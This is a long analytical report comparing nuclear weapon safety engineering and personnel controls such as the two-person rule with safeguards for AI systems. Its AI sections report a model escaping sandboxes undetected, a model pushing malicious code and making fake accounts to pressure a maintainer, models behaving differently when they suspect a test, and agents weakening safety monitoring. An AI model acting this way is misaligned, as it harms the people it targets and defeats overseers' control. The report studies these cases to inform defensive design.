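Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, asked a broader version of this question in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Researchers at Berkeley had studied how people on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at a nuclear power station ran dangerous operations with so few accidents. They credited leaders who put safety first, plenty of back-ups, constant training and a habit of learning from mistakes, an explanation known as high-reliability theory. The sociologist Charles Perrow, by contrast, thought that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave operators little time to intervene, and that back-ups can make things worse by adding complexity. Sagan added that organisations have conflicting goals and that people have reasons to hide near misses, which limits what anyone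 can learn from them.

Evidence from military archives contradicted the optimists' view, even though Sagan thought nuclear weapons should be a favourable case for them because the stakes were obvious and the record looked good.

The B-52 that crashed near Thule in 1968 was monitoring an American radar station built to detect Soviet missiles. If commanders lost contact with the station, the crew could tell them whether the Soviets had attacked it or a communications line had failed. This guarded against a false alarm, but the bomber carried four hydrogen bombs. If one had exploded with a nuclear yield near the base, commanders could have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber while sensors detected a nuclear explosion, which would have looked very much like the start of a war. Sagan found no sign that the planners had considered that one accident could cut off both.

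Todd La Porte of the Berkeley group objected in a 1994 article, *A Strawman Speaks Up*, that the group had described how a few unusual organisations worked and had never promised that others could prevent accidents by copying them. Decades also passed without an accidental nuclear explosion, which a defender of high reliability can cite, but the accident record is too short to settle the matter.

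Sagan wrote mostly about Air Force crews and command posts, so his argument applies to the laboratories only indirectly. The recall of Brumleve's memorandum fits the claim that organisations bury bad news. Shay's success supports the Berkeley view. So does an episode from the early 1970s, when Sandia found that current surges could char a circuit board in the new W72 weapon, and its managers immediately asked the government to stop production and recall the units already delivered. Stevens calls this at least the fifth time the laboratories had admitted a safety fault in their own designs. At Thule, the conventional explosive went off without a nuclear yield, which was a success of weapon design even if the planners had not thought carefully about the flight.

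### Los Alamos and Y-12

Three later failures were unrelated to accidental warhead detonation. In July 2004, Los Alamos director Peter Nanos stopped almost all work at the laboratory after staff reported two classified computer disks missing and a laser injured a student's eye. Some operations stayed shut for months, and cost estimates ranged from about $120 million to more than $360 million. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed. Someone had prepared bar codes for them and entered them in the inventory.

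In June 2013 another Los Alamos director, Charles McMillan, paused work at the laboratory's plutonium facility because of weaknesses in criticality safety, the prevention of accidental nuclear chain reactions. Two years earlier, technicians had broken the spacing rules by placing several plutonium rods side by side for a photograph. Criticality safety specialists had been leaving, and the laboratory took more than three years to restart all the work.

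The third failure was at Y-12, the Tennessee plant that stores and processes weapons uranium. On 28 July 2012 three peace activists, among them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and reached the building that holds highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans and hammered on the wall before a guard confronted them. The department's inspector general found "troubling displays of ineptitude" in the response to alarms, and cameras that had been broken for months. Y-12 is a production plant, so the break-in is poor evidence about weapon designers, but security is part of surety, and the plant belongs to the same weapons complex as the laboratories, under the same federal agency.

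### The 2025 investigation

In April 2024 someone made a confidential complaint about the parts that keep a nuclear weapon safe while technicians at Pantex assemble it or take it apart. Sandia designs most of these parts, and the Kansas City plant makes or buys them. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) opened a formal investigation, interviewed about forty current and former employees, and sent its findings to the Energy Secretary on 17 October 2025. It found no immediate safety concern about any specific part at Pantex. It did identify 19 opportunities for improvement and singled out five for priority:

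- finding out how far an adverse safety culture extends at Sandia;
- tightening the requirements for measuring equipment and settling disagreements about them;
- assessing the combined effect when one part deviates from its design in several ways;
- relying less on existing acceptance tests as the only reason to approve a deviation;
- examining how NNSA's Kansas City office responded to known measurement problems.

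The finding about Sandia's culture bears most directly on the surety tradition. Several people who worked on measurement or on approving deviations said managers had retaliated against them for raising concerns, or that they feared retaliation. They described lost duties, poor performance reviews and exclusion from important meetings. The board cautioned that opinions were mixed and that the few people interviewed may not represent their organisations. But few people have the clearance and knowledge to spot a fault in these parts, so silencing even a handful of engineers could matter a good deal. The board suggested that Sandia consider recording minority technical opinions when it approves deviations, much as the joint safety reviews have done since 1960.

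At Kansas City, one approval without adequate technical justification had allowed the use of more than 300 gauges that may not have met accuracy requirements. This could weaken the independence that weapon safety depends on, because a faulty gauge can let the same defect through in many parts. Pantex usually can't catch such defects, since many parts arrive assembled and sealed. Subsidiaries of Honeywell run both Sandia and Kansas City, so the designer who judges a deviation and the manufacturer who caused it have the same parent company.

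Reports from the Pantex assembly floor are mixed. *Crossed wires inside nuke make it past Pantex quality control inspection* (Parsons, 2023) reported that technicians crossed two colour-coded, labelled wires in a weapon in September 2023 and that a quality inspection missed the error. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board described another case in which one engineer did both the peer review and the independent review of a part's paperwork, and technicians then installed the part before the plant had finished re-accepting it. But the contractor responded as it should under the surety tradition when a small metal fitting went missing in January 2024. It assumed the fitting had fallen into the weapon, stopped work and made the unit safe, according to *Pantex Plant Activity Report for Week Ending February 2, 2024* (Holloway and Stott, 2024).

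The Energy Department was due to send the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board a response to the investigation by 15 April 2026. The board told Congress in July that it had not received one. Access problems had also prevented the board from reviewing Pantex's electrical testers, which help protect weapons from stray current.

### Weapons, groups and whole laboratories

Surety is most reliable when it is built into the weapon. Passive parts work even if people nearby are careless, and refitted weapons stayed safer after the managers who had argued over them retired. The hardware still depends on the people who make and measure it, so the gauges at Kansas City matter.

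The surety tradition also belongs to certain groups. Stevens's department began with about half a dozen technical staff, and Shay was one member of a review group. Stevens writes that anyone assessing safety needs committed management, some independence, and, most importantly, deep knowledge of the relevant science and technology. The complaints at Sandia in 2025 were mainly about management commitment and independence, and came from people who appear to have had the knowledge.

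The evidence that surety is a property of whole laboratories is much weaker. Sandia's leaders rejected the refits that its engineers had recommended, Livermore fought Sandia's safety system, and Los Alamos lost control of its plutonium work while remaining responsible for several warheads in the stockpile. Stevens wanted responsibility for safety to run up the ordinary chain of management to the laboratory's president. It sometimes did, but in 1974 the managers in that chain rejected the refits.

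## Can weapon-safety design rules be applied to AI systems?

Sandia designs a small part of a warhead to behave predictably in any accident. This approach suits the conventionally engineered parts of an AI system fairly well, including the computers a model runs on, the networks they connect to, and the passwords and permissions that let it act. It works poorly for the model itself, which is a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusted during training.

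### Isolation

For an AI system, isolation would mean that the model has no route to a dangerous action. A model on a machine with no outside connection can't break into a hospital's network, whatever it has learned. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), holds its test environments to this standard. After an incident in July 2026, AISI (2026) wrote that these environments must prevent harm by models "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

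People can easily assume that an AI system is isolated when it is not. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found only three of the cases because it overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Sandia's early engineers made much the same mistake when they assumed that melting solder would break a circuit. A computer with no network hardware is passively isolated, as weapon designers like, whereas a setting in a configuration file is closer to a procedure because somebody has to get it right every time.

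Unlike a fire, a capable model can look for the weakest point in a barrier. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, against less than 15 per cent for earlier models, according to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps, which suggests that better barriers still help a good deal.

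Plummer and Greenwood remark that a perfect barrier makes a weapon perfectly safe, but useless. The same problem applies to AI models, because companies want them to send email, run code and order supplies. Even a disconnected model produces text that people read and act on. If someone asks it how to make a pathogen more contagious, giving the answer is itself the dangerous action, and disconnecting the model from the network does not prevent it.

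### Incompatibility

Language models have no equivalent of a strong link's unique signal, because commands and all other input reach them as text. A sentence in a web page can pass for an instruction from the user, much as stray current could arm an old ready/safe switch. Developers train models to disregard such sentences and to refuse harmful requests, but this training does not always work. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) cites automated methods for generating strings of text that get past a model's safeguards.

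The gate is better placed outside the model. For example, an AI agent could be allowed to prepare a chemical synthesis, but a separate controller would start it only after receiving a digital signature made with a key stored in hardware that the agent can't reach. A random guess at a 128-bit code succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts, so cryptography protects against guessing far better than a strong link's 24 pulses.

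The remaining weakness is the person who holds the key. A signature proves that somebody approved an action, but not that they understood it. Unlike a warhead, an AI system can also try to pressure that person into giving approval. In the July incident, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during an AISI test, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports no real-world harm.

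### Inoperability

An AI agent's weak link could be its electricity, its computing time or its credentials (the passwords or digital tokens that give it access to other systems), because engineers can make any of these fail early. Credentials that expire after a few minutes unless a separate system renews them are probably the closest equivalent to a capacitor with a low melting point. If that system crashes or loses contact, the agent loses its access even if nobody has noticed a problem.

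An AI system's cut-off must act before the system can do damage, just as a warhead's capacitor must fail before its strong link in a fire (the "thermal race"). Credentials that last an hour do not protect against an agent that needs ten minutes to do damage. In a warhead, the heat that threatens the strong link also destroys the capacitor, but no physical process cuts a model's power when it behaves badly. Unless the cut-off runs on a timer, something has to detect the behaviour first, and the detector can miss it.

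Aerospace engineers have an established way to build such a cut-off, called the Simplex architecture. A complicated, unproven controller flies the aircraft while a much simpler mechanism monitors the flight and switches to a verified back-up when the aircraft nears the edge of its safe range. *GURU* (2026) extends this architecture to teams of AI agents, using a rules engine to determine when conventional, validated software should take over. The approach works where engineers can define the safe range in advance, as they can for airspeed, but this would be much harder for an agent that negotiates contracts.

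The system also has to be safe when it stops. Designers want a warhead to become a dud in a fire, but an AI system that runs a power grid or a chemical reactor can't simply shut down. And a thief who copies a model's weights to another computer leaves behind the weak links its owner installed.

### Independence of barriers

AI safeguards often lack the independence that weapon designers try to build in, because they come from a common source. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) notes that developers now commonly use one language model to monitor another. If the two have the same blind spots, the monitor will tend to miss the actions it is meant to stop.

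In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether independently written versions of a program could check one another. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same program without communicating. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs that coding agents wrote using 23 models. They also found substantial common failure.

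Language models show the same tendency outside programming. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. When models graded other models, each grader overrated those weaker than itself because it accepted mistakes that it also made. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors grow more similar as models improve. These results come mostly from quiz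 questions and don't show how often two models would overlook the same sabotage, but they are a reason not to assume by default that models' errors are independent.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten would fail together once in ten billion trials if their failures were independent, and once in ten if they were perfectly correlated. The paper compares seven techniques for making models behave as intended with seven general ways in which such techniques can fail, and tentatively concludes that many of the failures are shared. One is that a developer may be unwilling to use a technique that makes its model less useful, however well the technique works. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for layered safeguards, includes a proof that adding layers can't certify a combined failure rate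 below the rate of shared failures. Weapon designers face the same difficulty with two strong links.

Safety layers can be useful even if they share some faults. The software engineer Les Hatton showed that using several versions of a program may usefully improve reliability without the versions being fully independent. AI developers can get closer to independence, as weapon designers do, by combining different mechanisms, such as a blocked network port and a model that reads an agent's reasoning. Adding a second language model from another company provides much less independence.

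### What must never happen?

Walske could define the forbidden event as a nuclear yield above a stated size. Engineers can measure yield and can list the few parts that have to work for it to occur. Nobody has an equally short list for a general-purpose model. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) complain that AI developers neither define nor quantify the "large-scale catastrophe" they promise their models won't cause. They argue that safety has meaning only for a particular use in a particular setting. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a specific aircraft design and have no test for vehicles in general.

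Narrow prohibitions are much easier. "This agent must never open valve 7 without a signature" is about as precise as Walske's limit, and an engineer can trace every wire and permission that leads to the valve. But a list of such prohibitions will never be complete for a system that people use for thousands of purposes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) identifies the same limit in the probabilistic methods that the nuclear industry pioneered, which assume that analysts can largely specify in advance how a system can fail.

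Learned behaviour makes it harder to check that a system has no dangerous responses. In conventional automatic-braking software, a designer decides how the car will respond to each radar reading, and a reviewer can read the code. Lohn (2020) points out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that a learned system makes those decisions in use, after certification has finished. Reviewers have no design drawing to check for the dangerous response.

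### Three million clean trials

Testing is the obvious substitute for a drawing. Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each trial. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough clean trials to push that chance down to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

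| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

A single failure along the way raises the last figure to about 4.7 million.

Unlike weapon designers, AI developers can run three million trials. A thousand copies of a model, each taking a minute per trial, would finish them in 50 hours. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts.

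The harder requirement is that the trials represent real use. Developers usually test a model on examples from the same collection that supplied its training data, and Lohn warns that real operations will include situations unlike any of them. Attackers are a worse problem, because an attacker may spend weeks searching for one input that causes a failure, and three million ordinary inputs may not include it. A person or a program also has to recognise each failure, and if half are missed, the tester needs six million trials instead of three million. The tester also has to start the count again for each new version of the model, unless they can show that the change didn't matter.

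Even a proven failure rate of one in a million might be too high. Walske's accident limit applies to events that happened about once a year, whereas a model that handles 100 million requests a day would fail 100 times a day at that rate. Lohn similarly calculated that a system classifying ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997 per cent to meet an aviation standard for fairly minor equipment, one failure in a thousand hours. The best image classifiers of 2020 erred more than once in a hundred images. Models have improved greatly since then, so those error rates are out of date, but the number of users has also grown, so any given error rate now produces more failures.

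### A component that can recognise the test

Unlike a capacitor, a model may behave differently when it detects a test, and models are getting better at detecting tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports on pre-release tests of frontier models. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

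A model can consider the possibility and still behave as it would have anyway, so the 96 per cent doesn't measure how far the results are off. Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring this. In 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, signals inside the model linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The blogger peralice found a large effect in a small, explicitly tentative experiment, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that invited cheating, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. That fell to 7 per cent when peralice added a line saying that the environment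 was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, the same line reduced cheating only from 57 to 53 per cent.

Test recognition could severely weaken the three-million-trial calculation. In the worst case, a model would always behave well when it suspected a test, and would suspect one in 96 per cent of trials. Only the other 120,000 trials would then provide information about how it behaves when it does not suspect a test. If all of those were clean, they would rule out a failure rate above about one in 40,000, which is 25 times weaker than the target. The tester would need 75 million trials to reach the target, and even then the 4 per cent that the model failed to recognise might not be representative.

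A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran AISI's July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether the cause was improved training or recognition of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Engineers who test an improved capacitor in a furnace don't have this problem, because a capacitor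 cannot recognise a test.

Weapon designers can base a safety argument on melting points as well as tests, but nobody has yet found a property of a trained model that is as dependable. An AI developer could still make a safety argument about the equipment around the model that doesn't depend on how the model behaves in tests. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that nuclear engineers supplement probabilities with deterministic analysis, in which they analyse a limited set of bad events without estimating how likely they are. The developer could do the same by assuming that the model is trying to escape and then showing that the network, the credentials and the signature check would stop it.

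Such arguments need hostile reviewers, as they do at Sandia, and AI companies have begun to bring some in. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an independent evaluator, examines Anthropic's case about its own models. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. METR expects different terms in future.

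### The debate over the nuclear comparison

Most writing that compares AI with nuclear weapons is about treaties, arms races and regulators. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works and sorts them into four problem areas, none of which is warhead engineering. The usual objections to the comparison are that AI is general-purpose, digital, hard to detect, developed by private companies, and quick to change in unpredictable ways. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because learning why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also informative. One reviewed work, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, does draw on weapon design. It uses the history of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China to judge whether rival countries could share "Permissive Action Links for AI", named after the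 coded locks on warheads. Sharing more complex technologies required more trust, because explaining a safeguard can expose secrets.

Ee and colleagues made the engineering comparison in 2023. They opened their argument for layered AI safeguards with the Goldsboro accident and listed Sandia's detonation safety as one of their models. But they advised against copying the nuclear power industry directly, because reactors come in a few well-understood designs, their accidents follow a standard course, and operators can shut them down to a safe state. They preferred cybersecurity as a model because its systems change quickly and determined adversaries look for gaps. Cybersecurity is closer to AI in these respects, but its record is much weaker than that of weapon surety. In the SolarWinds attack, which they cite, hackers linked to Russia infected 18,000 organisations through a software supplier's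 updates.

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, accept only part of the nuclear comparison. They think talk of an AI arms race is misleading, partly because AI is "not itself a weapon" but a way of supporting or automating decisions. But they want AI in military and other critical systems to meet the kind of numerical risk limits that nuclear engineers pioneered. They reproduce a common industrial scheme whose strictest level allows a safety function to fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Walske's accident limit is ten times stricter than the tougher end of that range. They also argue that elected bodies and regulators should set the limits, and they accuse AI companies of setting their own. Weapon safety is an awkward precedent for this, since a Pentagon official set its limits in a letter. Their objection to the arms-race parallel doesn't affect the design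 rules, because a gate that needs a signature works equally well on things that aren't weapons.

Sandia has also been working on this problem. Acquesta (2024), in *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications*, told an industry conference that NNSA's laboratories regard trusted AI as necessary for their national security mission. By July 2025 Sandia had spent five years on a research programme called Trusted AI. *A Systems Perspective on Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (INCOSE, 2025), a systems engineering society's notice for a talk by the programme's leader, David Stracuzzi, mentions an effort to develop a certification process for AI-based systems and lists the remaining research gaps as a topic of the talk.

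## Could the two-person rule and personnel screening govern high-risk AI work?

An approval requirement is only as reliable as the person who signs off. Work at Pantex depends on people in a similar way. Partway through dismantling a warhead, technicians are handling a weapon that has lost some of its built-in protection, so safety depends much more on what they do. The Department of Energy has two main controls over the people in the room. The two-person rule prohibits anyone from being alone with a critical item or task, and the Human Reliability Program (HRP) screens the people who may serve as one of the two.

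### Two people within six feet

The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026), an order dated 5 August, sets five conditions for members of a two-person team. Each member must have HRP certification, authorised access to the area, technical knowledge of the task, and knowledge of the safety and security requirements. Each must also be in a position to detect a wrong or unauthorised act and do something about it.

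A two-person team must be present whenever a nuclear explosive is not behind a dual-lock system or another security system that safety reviewers have evaluated. The rule is stricter for the most vulnerable arrangements, such as an exposed charge of conventional explosive or a weapon connected to an electrical tester. In those cases, nobody may come within about six feet alone. Someone reads each step aloud, the team carries it out, and then someone records that it is done. If the two can't both step back from the weapon during the reading, a third person must read. Both team members watch every operation and are responsible for it.

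The two-person rule guards against honest mistakes, including forgotten steps, and against sabotage or theft by one person. It does little against two people who conspire or share a bad habit. For example, the Los Alamos technicians who lined up plutonium rods for a photograph were not working alone.

Double sign-off is a much weaker control than the two-person rule because the second signatory approves a description of the work, perhaps hours before it is done, while a two-person team watches the work happen. One person can also end up signing twice, as happened with the paperwork for one part at Pantex.

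Hardware can enforce the rule or partly replace it. Mechanical locks enforced two-man access to the vaults that held early weapons' nuclear cores, according to *nuclear safety* (2023), a post on the personal blog Computers Are Bad. Missile crews were later allowed to depart from a strict two-man policy once coded locks were in service.

### Who may be one of the two

The Department of Energy created the Human Reliability Program (HRP) in 2004 by merging two older screening programmes. Its rules, in Part 712 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Human Reliability Program*), apply to people who can reach, move or guard the most sensitive quantities of nuclear material, who work on or guard nuclear explosives, or who know the weak points in the protection of nuclear shipments.

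A site can nominate other jobs for screening if they could significantly affect national security, subject to a senior official's approval. That wording seems broad enough to cover, say, the administrators of a laboratory computer that holds a dangerous AI model. But before nominating a job, managers must consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make the screening unnecessary, and use those controls if feasible.

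A candidate needs a Q clearance, which gives access to nuclear weapons secrets, and must not have used a hallucinogen in the past five years. Some jobs also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph test. The other checks continue for as long as the person holds the job:

| Check | Who carries it out | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Review of behaviour and performance | Supervisor | Every year |
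| Medical assessment | Designated physician | Every year, or more often if needed |
| Psychological interview | Designated psychologist | Every year |
| Written psychological test | Designated psychologist | At entry, then every third year |
| Drug and alcohol tests | Site testing programme | At entry, then at random at least once every 12 months |
| Review of the security file | Department security specialist | Every year |

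An HRP management official weighs the results, and a federal certifying official decides. Any doubt counts against the candidate.

Supervisors look for 13 kinds of warning sign, from arrests and drug use to repeated money trouble and moodiness. Programme participants must report any condition that needs medication or treatment, and any worrying behaviour they see in certified colleagues. People with nuclear explosive duties may not drink alcohol in the eight hours before a scheduled shift. Anyone who fails to appear within two hours of being notified of a random test counts as having refused it.

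A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must take them off HRP duties immediately and tell the management official within 24 hours. The person receives written notice within five business days. This temporary removal is a precaution and is not in itself grounds for stopping their pay. If the management official can't resolve the concern, the case goes to the site's senior federal manager, who can reinstate the person, extend the removal or revoke the certification.

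Someone who loses certification has 20 working days to ask the manager to reconsider or to request a hearing before an administrative judge. At the hearing, they must show that the decision was clearly erroneous or that extraordinary circumstances justify recertification. Evidence that they have reformed since the decision doesn't count. Either side can then ask an under secretary for a final ruling.

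The Human Reliability Program covers roughly 11,000 people, judging by its paperwork. The Department of Energy's *Supporting Statement for the Human Reliability Program*, written in about 2022, estimates that contractor staff complete 41,365 forms a year, about four each, which implies some 10,300 people. Federal employees make up another 5 to 10 per cent of participants. A department notice gives 41,321 "respondents", but that figure appears to count a person once for each form. The department's estimate of 10,340 certification forms for 2009 suggests that the programme's size has been fairly stable.

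The sections on certification show no amendment after June 2023, but the Department of Energy has considered giving the whole regulation, Part 712, an expiry date. In May 2026 its *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set out a rule under which Part 712 would lapse after five years unless the department extended it. Part 712 and a few other regulations were given five years because the department judged that they affected its ability to protect people, facilities, materials and information. Many others would have had only one year, including Part 708, which protects contractor employees who report wrongdoing. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July after objections, but an identical proposal was still pending that month, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

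### How well do these controls work?

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), report that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They also warn managers not to assume that background checks will solve the problem or that colleagues will act on warning signs.

Audits of the department's screening have found uneven administration. In 2009 the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General concluded that sites needed uniform rules on drinking before duty and on whether the programme's own managers should be certified. A Department of Energy (2017) inspection at Oak Ridge did not substantiate allegations of improper drug testing and unequal discipline, but it confirmed that managers had been slow to give employees written notice of removal. No rule then required such notice in every case.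 A 2018 rewrite of the regulation set a five-day limit for giving it.

In *The Department of Energy's Federal Substance Abuse Testing Program* (2020), the inspector general found lapses in the drug testing of federal employees, a wider group than the HRP covers, but the records were too poor to show how serious the lapses were. Government Executive's *IG dings Energy for insufficient drug testing* (2020) reports that the department had missed its annual target of randomly testing 30 per cent of staff in designated jobs.

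Outsiders can learn the least from the most recent of these audits, *Implementation and Administration of the Human Reliability Program* (2024), which covers the Savannah River site. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General withheld the report because it contains controlled nuclear information. The office did publish a recommendation to review possible gaps in access controls at the site's K-Area, which stores plutonium.

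These audits mostly examine whether sites followed the procedures. They don't show how many dangerous people the screening stopped, which would be hard to measure because such people are rare. Suppose five of the 11,000 participants intended harm, and a yearly review caught four of them but also wrongly flagged 2 per cent of everyone else. Managers would remove 224 people, 220 of them innocent. Removal has to be reversible for innocent people and do them little harm, or supervisors will hesitate to use it.

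The two-person rule looks stronger in the same example. The chance that a randomly chosen participant is one of the five is 1 in 2,200, but the chance that two randomly chosen participants are both among the five is about 1 in 6 million. That advantage disappears if a plotter can choose a partner, so the person who wants access should not pick the second person.

Both controls also depend on people speaking up, and the complaints of retaliation at Sandia suggest that this can carry a price.

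Participants give up privacy, as the list of what they must disclose shows. The department told the White House budget office that the programme's standard forms collect nothing sensitive, but one of them records a breath-alcohol result. It estimated that contractors' time on the forms costs about $406,000 a year, excluding the medical examinations, the interviews and the work they delay. Nobody can start HRP duties before certification, and anyone who takes five or more consecutive days of sick leave must see one of the programme's medical staff before returning to normal duties. It is harder to know how many good engineers these requirements deter from applying.

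### Which AI tasks suit the rule?

AI companies have already adopted part of the two-person rule for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that access to storage holding its weights required approval from more than one party, and Anthropic announced two-party authorisation for access to weights in May 2025. Unless the second person also watches what the first does with that access, both controls are closer to double sign-off than to the nuclear rule.

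Copying weights out of a company's protected systems is probably the best candidate for the full rule. It is a single act with a clear beginning and end, and a competent engineer can tell a correct copy from a wrong one. But there may be other ways to get the file. A technician can't touch a warhead without entering the bay, whereas the weights are also on the servers that run the model for customers, and an administrator may be able to read those disks without asking anyone for a copy. The company would have to close such routes first.

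Switching off monitoring is also a discrete act that two people can understand. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. Agents therefore should not have that permission at all. Weakening or switching off monitoring could instead require the approval of two engineers. If a faulty monitor blocked work at night, the agents would stay paused until both engineers were available.

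The two-person rule is much less useful for a large training run. Two engineers can check the data, the computing budget, the network isolation and the conditions for stopping. But they can't tell from those checks whether the finished model will be able to help someone make a pathogen, so they can't detect the most important error. Staff may also change the data or the settings during the weeks the run lasts. A pair could check each change, but judging the model requires testing and a separate decision.

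An AI agent that operates hazardous equipment can act too quickly for two people to check every step. The nuclear procedure depends on each step being slow enough to read aloud. If an agent issues 200 commands an hour, two observers have 18 seconds for each, and they will probably start approving commands out of habit. It would be better for them to review only the few steps that can't be undone, such as turning on a furnace or loading a new chemical, and to rely on engineered limits for the steps in between.

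Full HRP screening would be hard to transfer to a private company. Q clearances generally go only to US citizens, which would exclude many AI researchers, and US disability law restricts the medical questions that employers may ask. A company could still copy the parts that don't need a government: a short list of named custodians, a yearly review, a duty to report concerns, immediate removal on full pay, and an appeal to someone outside the chain of command. It should also copy the requirement to look for tighter controls before screening people. If only 20 people can reach the weights, the company needs to screen only those 20, and the intrusion is easier to justify.

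### A request to copy a model

Suppose an engineer at an AI company wants to send a model's weights to a national laboratory for tests of dangerous abilities. The request identifies the exact file by its digital fingerprint and lists the destination machine, the purpose, and the date the laboratory will delete its copy.

A reviewer first asks whether the laboratory needs the weights. If its staff only want to query the model, they can do so over a secure connection, and the reviewer refuses the request. In this case they want to examine the model's internal workings, which requires the weights, so the reviewer lets the request proceed.

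The access system then confirms that the engineer's yearly review is current and that the engineer has not been temporarily removed. It randomly picks a second custodian from another team who knows the storage system and doesn't report to the engineer. The two sit at one screen. The custodian reads out the first step, the engineer types the command, and the custodian checks the command against the approved request before either of them runs it.

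The request names an isolated machine at the laboratory, but the engineer has pasted the address of a similarly named machine that is connected to the internet. The custodian stops the session without having to decide whether this was an innocent mistake, and the temporary key expires.

They stop rather than correct the address themselves. Under the Department of Energy's order, if approved procedures no longer cover a weapon's condition, technicians must make it safe, stop, and get a reviewed plan before resuming. The engineer likewise has to resubmit the request. The laboratory confirms the right address, a reviewer approves it, and a new pair makes the copy two days later. They check the copy's fingerprint against the original's and record the result.

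Double sign-off would not have stopped the weights from going to the wrong machine. The second person would have seen only the request, which had the right address, and would have signed it.

### Could an AI be the second person?

An AI model could meet several of the five conditions. It can have authorised access and know the requirements, and it may understand the task better than most engineers. It can read every command without getting bored, and it could stop a session faster than a person.

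The first condition is the obstacle to using an AI model as the second person. Certification under the Human Reliability Program (HRP) rests on years of observation by people who know the candidate. A model may recognise that it is being tested, and each new version is in effect a new candidate. If the worker is also an AI agent, both may miss the same problems. The nuclear rule also makes both people responsible for the operation, and it is unclear what responsibility would mean for a model.

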